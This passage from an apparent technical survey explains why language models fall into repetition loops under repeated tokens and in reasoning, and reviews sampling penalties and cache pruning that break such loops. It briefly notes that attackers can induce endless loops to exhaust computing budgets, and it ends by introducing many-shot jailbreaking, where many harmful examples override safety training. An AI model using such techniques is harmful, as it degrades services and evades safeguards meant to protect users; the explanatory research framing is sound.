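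Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, found the same contrast between LLaMA-2 and GPT-2. They also tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with a built-in substitute for the attention sink. Each of its heads has a learned number in the softmax denominator that takes up attention weight as an extra token would, but adds nothing to the head's output. This model also kept its normal attention pattern when the input was a single repeated token.

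If the extra number counts as much as one ordinary token, a word standing alone gets half the weight and passes on half its value. The second copy in a run passes on two thirds of the value, the third passes on three quarters, and the thousandth passes on nearly all of it. The extra number therefore keeps a long run from converging to the word standing alone, as it would under ordinary softmax. But the prefix still loses its influence, and neighboring copies late in the run are still almost impossible to tell apart.

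Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, addressed that last problem by putting position information into the values. They trained small two-layer models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters and then stop. One version rotated the values according to position, and the other rotated the queries and keys by the same amounts. At 2,000 letters, the version with rotated values copied every test string perfectly, and the version with rotated queries and keys copied none. On strings of a single repeated letter, the latter got every letter right but never stopped at the right point. This supports the idea that identical values cause the confusion.

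In the same paper, Guo and colleagues show that much larger models still have trouble with long runs. Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repeated letters. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters. This is the opposite of divergence, in which a model stops repeating too soon. The researchers also prove that in some simpler transformers, rounding makes the prediction stop changing once a run is long enough, so the prediction can still depend on the prefix but no longer on the run's length. The proof doesn't cover models that rotate queries and keys, as LLaMA does.

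Gated attention goes further and removes most of the need for a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head, made of learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector. A head with nothing useful to add can scale its output down to almost zero, whichever tokens it attended to. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest internal values fell from about 1,053 to 94. Sun and colleagues got a similar result with their 7-billion-parameter model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues stops at 128,000 tokens of context, far less than some deployed models accept.

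In the LLaMA models, the sink neurons create sinks by enlarging a vector, but a model trained differently can form sinks without such large values. Sun and colleagues changed how their model rescales its vectors and cut the largest value from 3,818 to 92, yet 42% of heads still had a sink. A patch aimed at the sink neurons might therefore do nothing in another architecture.

A gated model would be a good way to test why models diverge. A long run of repeated tokens both creates false sinks and weakens the influence of the instruction to repeat the word. Gating removes most of the sinks but leaves the averaging of values in place, so the instruction should still lose influence. If false sinks cause the divergence, a gated model should keep repeating the word for much longer than an ordinary one. If the instruction's loss of influence is enough to cause it, the two models should diverge at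 similar rates. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran this comparison.

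## Why reasoning models begin to repeat themselves

A reasoning model that starts to loop receives an ordinary question, reasons sensibly for a while and then writes the first repetition itself. This makes looping different from the disruption to a model's attention that a long run of identical words in a prompt can cause. Pipis and colleagues trace looping to imperfect training, which leaves the model assigning too little probability to the next useful step and relatively too much to something easy, such as restating a fact.

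### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. A looser definition would also count legitimate repetition, because mathematical reasoning often reuses expressions. When they required only 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%, but almost none of the newly counted answers they inspected across models were actually looping.

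| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Developers made most of these models by distillation, training a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". QwQ-32B was the teacher for both OpenThinker3 models. A student that learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, but OpenThinker3 1.5B loops more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues see this gap as the main sign that errors in learning cause loops.

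Harder problems also led to more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models. The researchers ranked the problems in each exam by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often solved the problem and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which can only happen once a model has an answer to present.

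Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some reinforcement learning on top of distillation, but it looped about as often as the version without reinforcement learning. The ordinary chat version of Phi-4 barely looped.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher takes the next logical step with probability $1-p$ and restates something earlier with probability $p$. The right logical step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of $n$ candidates it is, whereas restating is the same easy action whatever the problem.

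Pipis and colleagues formalize this with *n* equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct action. A student that can't tell the contexts apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them, $q_0$ for the easy action and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Training minimizes the average loss:

$$\ell=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss treats the hard actions alike, and for a given total it is smallest when they share that total equally, so each gets $(1-q_0)/n$. Substituting this leaves $-p\log q_0-(1-p)\log(1-q_0)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/q_0=(1-p)/(1-q_0)$, and therefore

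$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student learns the right probability *p* for the easy action but has to spread the rest evenly over *n* candidates for the useful step. The easy action becomes the most probable one when *n* exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is about 2.3 when *p* = 0.3. Two candidates would get 0.35 each, more than the easy action's 0.30, but three would get only 0.23 each, and five only 0.14. Greedy decoding then chooses the easy action every time, although the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time. Restating a fact brings the model back to the same decision, so it restates the fact again.

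In a language model, an action is a short stretch of text, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If several candidate actions begin with the same token, their probabilities add up for that token, so a real model might escape where the simplified derivation predicts a loop.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find their way through a star-shaped network. A start node leads to a central node, and five separate paths run from there to five end nodes. The prompt lists all the connections and names one end node as the goal, and the model writes out a walk toward it. The only choice of path is at the central node, and it is hard to learn because the model must work out which path contains the goal before taking the first step along it.

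The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 at every node and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3, which gives the derivation's odds of 0.30 to 0.14 at the central node. With greedy decoding, the trained model often bounced between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% it would get by picking a path at random. On a network with shorter paths, the same model learned which path to take, almost never failed and did not loop. With two layers instead of 12, the model looped again, returning to the start about 10 times per walk on average, and a one-layer model returned about 53 times. The same mechanism could explain why both small models and hard problems produce more loops. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed an error in the original experiments and retrained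 the models.

The evidence from real reasoning models is less direct, because they don't come with a list of their possible actions. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3 1.5B's answer to the letter-pairing problem, cut it off just before the final loop, and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed to solve the problem, but only one of the student's did. This result fits the theory well, but it comes from a single problem and relies on an AI judge.

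### Mistakes that recur

Some loops don't fit this account, because the model does move forward but keeps making the same mistake. Another AIME problem is to count the eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3 1.5B made an error that implied the last digit was 0, identified the contradiction and started over. It then repeated the error and reached the same contradiction several more times.

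Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by removing the hard choice from the star network. In the new training walks, the central node led to one of the five paths at random, and a walk that ended in the wrong place returned to the start and tried again. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model came close, with errors of around five percentage points, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The model ranked the same path first on 80% of consecutive visits to the central node, whereas independent errors would produce a match only about a fifth of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked path, however small its lead, so the model visited the path it favored almost 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases.

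At least part of the model's preference must come from what it learned in training rather than from copying its own earlier choice. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of cases, and greedy decoding never takes that path, so there was no earlier choice to copy. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favor paths not yet tried, the greedy loops disappeared and accuracy rose to 100%.

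When the correct choice is hard to learn, a model can also come to prefer a mistake it has already made. In a network with ten paths, Pipis and colleagues had the training walks take the correct path half the time and each of four wrong paths 12.5% of the time. Once the student has tried a wrong path and come back, it can recognize that path, but it still can't tell the other nine apart. The best it can do is assign 12.5% to the familiar path and split the remaining 87.5% equally among the others, at about 9.7% each. Because the familiar path is now the most probable, greedy decoding returns to it even though it has already failed. The trained student reached the goal in only 15% of cases.

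This version may be closest to the problem about divisibility by 22. The teacher, continuing from the contradiction at temperature 0.7, corrected the mistake in all 50 samples, while the student corrected it in 19. But when Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue from a later point, after the student had been going in circles, the teacher also got stuck under greedy decoding. Accumulated confused text can evidently trap a model that would have avoided the confusion on its own.

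### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

DeepSeek, like Alibaba, recommends a moderate temperature to keep its reasoning model from looping. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

The example with five candidates shows why a higher temperature helps. At temperature 0.2, the easy action gets about 90% of the probability and each hard one about 2%. At temperature 1, the easy action gets 30% and each hard one 14%, so the model soon tries something else. But temperature never changes which action ranks first, and it doesn't help the model identify which of the five candidates is right. A model that takes the correct path 14% of the time needs about seven attempts on average, compared with two for a model that takes it half the time.

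Pipis and colleagues measured a model's performance at temperature 1 in a version of the star network whose training walks took the correct path half the time and occasionally explored wrong ones. The model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal only 72% of the time. But in the experiment with small, persistent errors, temperature solved the problem almost completely, with walks about as long as a perfect learner's and accuracy rising to about 99%.

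The OpenThinker3 models behave more like the first case. At high temperatures they rarely loop, but their answers are still considerably longer than QwQ-32B's. Higher temperature hides much of the learning error, but the remaining error makes the answers longer.

### Attention before a loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model before it starts to loop. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, and riddles about who is lying. They distinguished numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. All kinds of models produced numerical loops, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models.

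Before a model enters a statement loop, its sentences begin to repeat in meaning while their wording still varies. Duan and colleagues sorted the internal vectors of a model's sentences into 200 clusters and found that the model cycled through the same few clusters before it repeated any sentence exactly. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or announced a new attempt, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

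Duan and colleagues then compared 50 looping answers with 50 normal ones. They looked at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe", which often open a sentence at a point where the next token is very uncertain. Both the number of these words and their share of the model's attention peaked just before the loop. They conclude that the words take up so much attention that the model gets stuck reconsidering its own reasoning.

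The comparison doesn't establish that attention is the cause. A model that is stuck will write "Wait" more often, and more copies of a word will receive more attention in total even if no single copy receives an unusual amount. To test whether attention causes the loops, researchers would have to reduce the attention to these words and see whether the loops disappeared, which Duan and colleagues did not do.

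Words like "wait" are also common in successful reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) identifies points at which a model's probability for an answer suddenly jumps. A "wait" before the jump typically extends the reasoning or starts an alternative, while one after it usually introduces a check of a solution the model already has. Duan and colleagues' warning system, which monitored the model's internal vectors, raised an alarm before 64–76% of statement loops, depending on the model, but also during 24–34% of normal answers. So the internal state that precedes a loop often occurs in answers that never loop.

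A third account links these words to training. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, the company Liquid AI attributes loops partly to "over-trained" tokens such as "Wait", which training has made disproportionately likely. Jais 3's developers added a short training stage that makes the token at the start of a loop less likely. If Liquid AI is right, the surge of "Wait" before a loop results from an error in learning.

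### Where the two accounts disagree

Pipis et al. and Duan et al. agree that loops tend to begin when a model can't work out how to proceed, and that higher temperature reduces them without removing the cause. Their explanations are largely compatible, since imperfect learning could cause the model to get stuck and a buildup of attention could then make the problem worse. But Duan et al. report no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation, and infer that looping results from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

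Their results look different once the two kinds of loop are separated. These are the rates on LoopBench at temperature 0.6:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

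Within each family, larger models produce fewer statement loops, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Numerical loops do not follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common with size, so counting both kinds together hides the decline in statement loops.

The numerical rates are also less reliable. Duan and colleagues count more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a loop because, they say, no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their published examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would end in 700 zeros and could count as a loop.

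Other studies mostly support the idea that larger models are less prone to repetition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed answers to AIME 2025 problems. With greedy decoding, 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures kept returning to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected, compared with 52% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *LoopGuard*, Xu and colleagues found that larger models also write for longer before collapsing into repetition. But size alone does not prevent loops, since of the four models tested in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), the two prone to very long loops had 26 and 31 billion parameters.

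The effect of distillation seems to depend on the student and teacher. Duan and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model that produced statement loops in 6.3% of its answers, fewer than the ordinary Qwen3 8B. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes four attempts to train a student on a teacher's assessment of the student's own answers. Three ended with the student repeating lines such as "OK, I think the code is correct." In all four, the measured gap between teacher and student was at least 4.6 times as large as in a successful run, where the teacher was a later version of the student. A close match between teacher and student may therefore matter more than whether a developer uses distillation.

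### Loops in the models of 2026

Small open models still loop often. Qwen3.5-0.8B repeated itself until it reached a 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The test used a temperature of 0.6, although Qwen recommends 1.0 for this model's reasoning mode and warns that it is prone to "thinking loops". With reasoning switched off, the same model solved 44–52% of the problems and almost never reached the limit, so the problems' difficulty alone can't explain the loops. The cause may be that a very small model learns long reasoning poorly, even for problems it can solve more directly.

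*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, found the same weakness in a somewhat larger related model, Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3.5-4B wrote some of the longest and most repetitive reasoning of the models tested, and did worst on the tasks where it repeated itself most.

The leading commercial models loop far less than open models. On LoopBench, with reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 4.7% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.3%. Nearly all were numerical loops, and each model produced only two statement loops in 700 answers. Neither looped on AIME 2025. Both models date from 2025, and Duan and colleagues ran them at their default settings, so the comparison with open models is approximate.

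The public evidence for stronger models released in 2026 is mostly anecdotal. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user of Claude Opus 4.6 reported in spring 2026 that the model had filled its reasoning with the word "are". Someone replied that this was a known issue that had previously affected DeepSeek and Codex models. Some complaints of repetition have a cause outside the model. Anthropic found that a software bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation had made it seem "forgetful and repetitive" between March 26 and April 10, 2026.

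Anthropic has also tracked a related failure called answer thrashing, in which a model gives an answer it recognizes as wrong and struggles to correct it. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that it occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Unlike a model caught in a true loop, a thrashing model can recover.

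## Why a loop that has started rarely ends

A loop tends to continue because the model grows more certain of the repeated text with each copy, and common decoding rules can turn near certainty into complete certainty. Without these effects, even a small chance of choosing a different token at each step should soon end the loop. Chen and Wang calculated when a model can still leave a loop, but did not address how loops begin.

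### The probability of another copy

During a loop, the context consists of the original text, some number of complete copies of a passage, and the beginning of the next copy. Because this context is predictable, researchers can feed a repeated passage to a model and measure at each position the probability of the token that would continue the loop, without waiting for the model to start looping.

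Suppose the passage has *L* tokens and the context already contains *n* copies. Let $s_{n,l}$ be the probability, under the chosen decoding rule, that the model produces the *l*-th token of the next copy. The probability of completing that copy is

$$Q_n=\prod_{l=1}^{L}s_{n,l}$$

If $T_k$ is the number of further complete copies after the first *k*, the probability that the loop survives for at least *m* more is

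$$P(T_k\ge m)=\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}Q_j$$

If a model gives each token in a 10-token passage a probability of 0.95, the probability of completing another copy under pure sampling, which draws from the model's full distribution, is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If the probabilities stay the same, the model writes $0.60/(1-0.60)$, or about 1.5, further copies on average. The chance of at least ten further copies is about 0.6%.

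With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the same loop never ends. Each loop token passes the threshold by itself, so the sampling rule discards all the alternatives. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They prove that for any threshold $\pi$ above 1/2, top-p locks a position exactly when the model's own probability for the loop token, *q*, satisfies

$$q\ge\pi$$

The model can leave a loop if even one position is unlocked. Suppose nine of the loop's ten tokens each have a probability of 0.95, but the last has 0.85 and the next most likely token at that position has 0.10. Top-p keeps both candidates there, so the loop token's share becomes 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, and the loop lasts for 8.5 more copies on average.

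A low temperature makes locking easier if the software applies it before top-p, as the widely used Transformers library does. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is then enough to lock a position at a threshold of 0.9. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, applies top-p first by default, so temperature doesn't affect whether a position locks.

### How certainty grows

In a real loop the probabilities rise with each copy instead of staying at 0.95, as Xu and colleagues found in 2022. Chen and Wang measured this self-reinforcement over up to 200 copies in 11 newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, along with lines of dialogue, list items and code that they wrote themselves.

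The results are expressed as log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which separate probabilities very close to 1. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, and 0.9975 has log-odds of 6. After 200 copies, the typical token's log-odds were between 6 and 18, depending on the model. A complete lock requires every token in the passage to pass the threshold, which took longer. Half the sentences were completely locked after 5 copies in the fastest model and 71 in the slowest.

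Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, while none were under pure sampling. Because the researchers supplied the repeated text, these figures show how persistent a loop is once it has started, but not how often a model would enter one.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* found the same growth in loops that models had entered on their own. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. For each copy of the repeated text, the study then found the position where the model could most easily leave the loop, which is where the loop token's logit had the smallest lead over its closest rival's. In GPT-2, the median of this smallest lead grew from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 1, the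 rival is about 70% as probable as the loop token when the lead is 0.36, and less than 3% as probable when it is 3.63.

In most of these loops the lead eventually leveled off, so pure sampling would eventually end them if the model could write forever. But that may take a very long time, especially at a low temperature. With a lead of 3.63, the loop token is 38 times as probable as its rival at temperature 1 and about 1,400 times as probable at 0.5.

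In the Pythia family, the lead leveled off at 3.0 in a model with 70 million parameters and at 4.8 in one with 1 billion. Larger models generally enter fewer loops, but these results suggest that the loops they do enter may be harder to escape.

The effect also appears in other kinds of models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with parts removed to save computing power, reports that the probabilities of repeated tokens quickly approach their maximum once a loop has formed. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

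### Near-locks

A loop can last until the output reaches its length limit even without an exact lock. Chen and Wang collected 360 structured outputs, such as tables, lists and JSON, from each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the settings the models' developers recommend, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. When the researchers kept the temperature at 0.6 but stopped discarding improbable tokens, no position could lock, yet 53 of Qwen's outputs and 40 of Llama's still looped to the limit.

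So truncation, the discarding of improbable tokens, causes only a minority of these endless loops. Most would have lasted to the limit anyway, because the chance of leaving the loop was so small. Raising the temperature to 1 without truncation reduced the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% at the recommended settings.

Loops that run to the limit are also a security concern, because attackers can induce them to exhaust a service's computing budget. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this threat among others.

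### Fixed and growing penalties

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty subtracts *d* from the loop token's logit, the log-odds of continuing fall by at most *d*. A position therefore stays locked whenever

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-d\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A fixed repetition penalty often only delays the lock, the point at which the loop's next token is certain to be chosen. At a top-p threshold of 0.9 with no penalty, the lock is guaranteed once that token's probability reaches 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise the required probability to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. The last of these corresponds to log-odds of 5.2, and the typical token in all 11 models passed that level by the 200th copy.

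A penalty that grows without limit will eventually outweigh the model's preference for the loop. That preference should be measured against tokens that haven't appeared yet, because the penalty may also lower the probability of alternatives that have. If the loop's next token has probability *q* and the unused tokens have total probability *r*, the model is certain to leave the loop eventually as the penalty keeps rising above $\ln(q/r)$, as long as *r* doesn't shrink toward zero.

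A frequency penalty, which subtracts a set amount for every earlier occurrence of a token, keeps growing as a loop repeats if it counts the whole context. But by default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. If the loop repeats a 24-token passage that uses a certain token once, that token can occur at most three times in those 64, so a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence never exceeds 1.5, however long the loop runs.

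Chen and Wang's measurements show the difference:

| Penalty added to top-p at 0.9 | Passages still locked, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty (subtracts 1 from any token already used) | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Frequency penalty, whole context | 0% |

The low ends of the two middle ranges come from a single model, Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, these penalties left more than half the passages locked.

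A penalty that grows each time a token repeats also suppresses repetition that the text needs. When the researchers added a frequency penalty of 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens, which covered the whole output, only 7 of Llama's 360 structured outputs looped to the limit, but the share of requested items the model produced fell from 66% to 43%.

Another common penalty has a more basic flaw. It divides a used token's logit by a set number if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that the result therefore depends on where a model's logits lie relative to zero. That position is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

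Suppose a used token has a logit of 10 and an unused one has 9. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the first to 7.7, so the unused token now has the higher logit. Logits of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 10 and 9 before the penalty, but the penalty lowers the first only to 0.77, so the used token still has the higher logit. Hollows ran five models with 5 added to every logit and again with 5 subtracted. At a penalty of 1.3, the two runs differed on 58–96% of the tokens chosen, depending on the model.

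The same penalty of 1.3 also damaged structured output, which has to reuse brackets, commas and quotation marks. On 200 real-world JSON formats, the share of valid outputs from a 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 97% to 23%. At a penalty of 1.1, the default in the program Ollama, it was still 95.5%. Converting the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty removes the dependence on the zero point. This brought validity at 1.3 back to 97%, but the penalty then suppresses repetition less.

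### The gap in DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a penalty on repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. It acts only when a token would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and it grows with the length of the match:

$$d=0.8\times1.75^{\,M-2}$$

Here *M* is the number of tokens that already match, and the numbers are the default settings. The penalty starts at 0.8 for a match of two tokens and rises to 4.3 for five and about 70 for ten. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier match of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that disturbed the logits equally often without looking for matches made almost no difference.

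Some repetition, such as the speaker labels in a dialogue, is part of a text's format. DRY therefore treats certain characters as sequence breakers. By default, these are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. DRY never penalizes a breaker, and a match can't extend across one. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, DRY penalized formatting tokens more than 23 times as often.

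Chen and Wang found that the breakers also let some loops continue. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, a match can't be longer than *g* − 1, so the penalty never exceeds $0.8\times1.75^{\,g-3}$. That limit is 4.3 when *g* is 6 and 13.1 when *g* is 8. JSON has a quotation mark or colon every few tokens, so DRY's penalty soon stops growing in the kind of text that loops most. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured outputs and none of its prose.

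To test this, the researchers inserted colons at regular intervals into ordinary sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the passages that locked under top-p stayed locked after they added DRY, compared with 0.2% with a colon after every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 passages, which is strong evidence that the breakers are responsible. Naturally occurring loops had the same pattern. Across six models, 199 outputs looped despite DRY, and none of those loops had a breaker-free stretch longer than seven tokens.

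Chen and Wang's remedy is to count how often a continuation has occurred. Their penalty looks at the last 24 tokens, finds earlier places where the same 24 tokens appeared, and counts how many times each candidate came next. If a candidate has done so *c* times, and *c* is at least 2, its penalty is

$$d=0.8\times3^{\,c-2}$$

This rule gives a penalty of 0.8 for two occurrences, 7.2 for four and 65 for six. A penalty of 37.6 would overcome the strongest preference for a loop that the researchers measured in any model, so six occurrences are enough. Breakers make no difference, because the rule counts occurrences regardless of what the matching text contains.

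The count can work alongside DRY or replace its length-based penalty. The researchers compared both versions on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. They also tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 and on 320 attempts at tasks that asked for exact copying.

| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops to the limit | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | Copying tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
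| Default | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% | 246 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% | 46 |
| DRY and count | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% | 28 |
| Count only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% | 138 |

The count ended almost every loop before the limit, with or without DRY. DRY also lowered Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 by 14.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.5 points and Llama's by 5.1.

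Mathematical reasoning constantly reuses expressions, and DRY starts to penalize this repetition after only two matching tokens. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a+5)(b+2), then gave its final answer as (a+5)(a+2). On many of the other problems it no longer solved under DRY, Qwen ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. They let DRY look back over only 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096, but Qwen still scored 9.2 points below its default on MATH-500 when the range was shortened to 1,024. Model size may explain more of the difference, since the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did lose accuracy on GSM8K. Neither group tested DRY on a large model with harder problems.

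The count alone looks like the better choice for reasoning, but it still blocks much of the copying a user might request. On four of the five models, it produced 4 to 7 percentage points fewer of the requested items than DRY did.

### Removing the loop from the model's memory

Penalties and temperature change how the software picks a token, but they leave the repeated text in the context, which still makes another copy more likely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* tried raising GPT-2's temperature whenever a loop began. This removed exact loops, but the text was no more coherent than with the best fixed temperature. The study attributes this to the repeated text that remains in the context.

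*LoopGuard* changes the context. A transformer caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. When memory is short, some systems keep only the tokens that have received the most attention. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes loops worse, because in a loop the repeated tokens get most of the attention, and the system discards the varied text that might have helped the model stop repeating itself.

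LoopGuard monitors the most recent 256 tokens for three signs of a loop:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its original size.
- The model has given its first choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row.

If at least two of the signs are present and the repetition persists, LoopGuard deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older context and some recent text from outside the loop. The repeated text stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it.

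Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with prompts designed to cause loops. They call this test set LoopBench, but it is unrelated to the LoopBench by Duan and colleagues. With a full cache and greedy decoding, 93.5–100% of the outputs looped, compared with 1.3–2.7% with LoopGuard. The timing of the pruning mattered, since pruning the cache continually, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8% of outputs looping.

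These figures probably overstate the benefit. An output counted as a loop only if it ran to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed, so one that repeated itself for several hundred tokens and then stopped would not count. LoopGuard also intervened 4.8 times per output on average, which suggests the models often began repeating themselves again. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. On a separate test of questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly above the 50.5 for a full cache, so the pruning doesn't seem to damage ordinary answers.

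LoopGuard and the repetition penalties can miss a model that repeats an idea in new words. When Chen and Wang added the count to DRY, repetition fell overall, but the share of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs that were mostly near-duplicate lines with no exact loop rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. Reasoning models can repeat themselves in this way even when no penalty is applied. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Qwen3-0.6B never looped exactly on 18 word problems at a temperature of 0.2, but on 13 of them it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens.

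## Many examples of the same behavior in one prompt

A repeated behavior can influence a model even when no sentence recurs. If a prompt contains fifty different questions, each followed by a different rude answer, the model's next answer is more likely to be rude. The model picks up the pattern through in-context learning, much as it can pick up translation from three pairs of words. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reported in 2024 that a long enough series of examples could lead models to give harmful responses despite their safety training.

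### The power law

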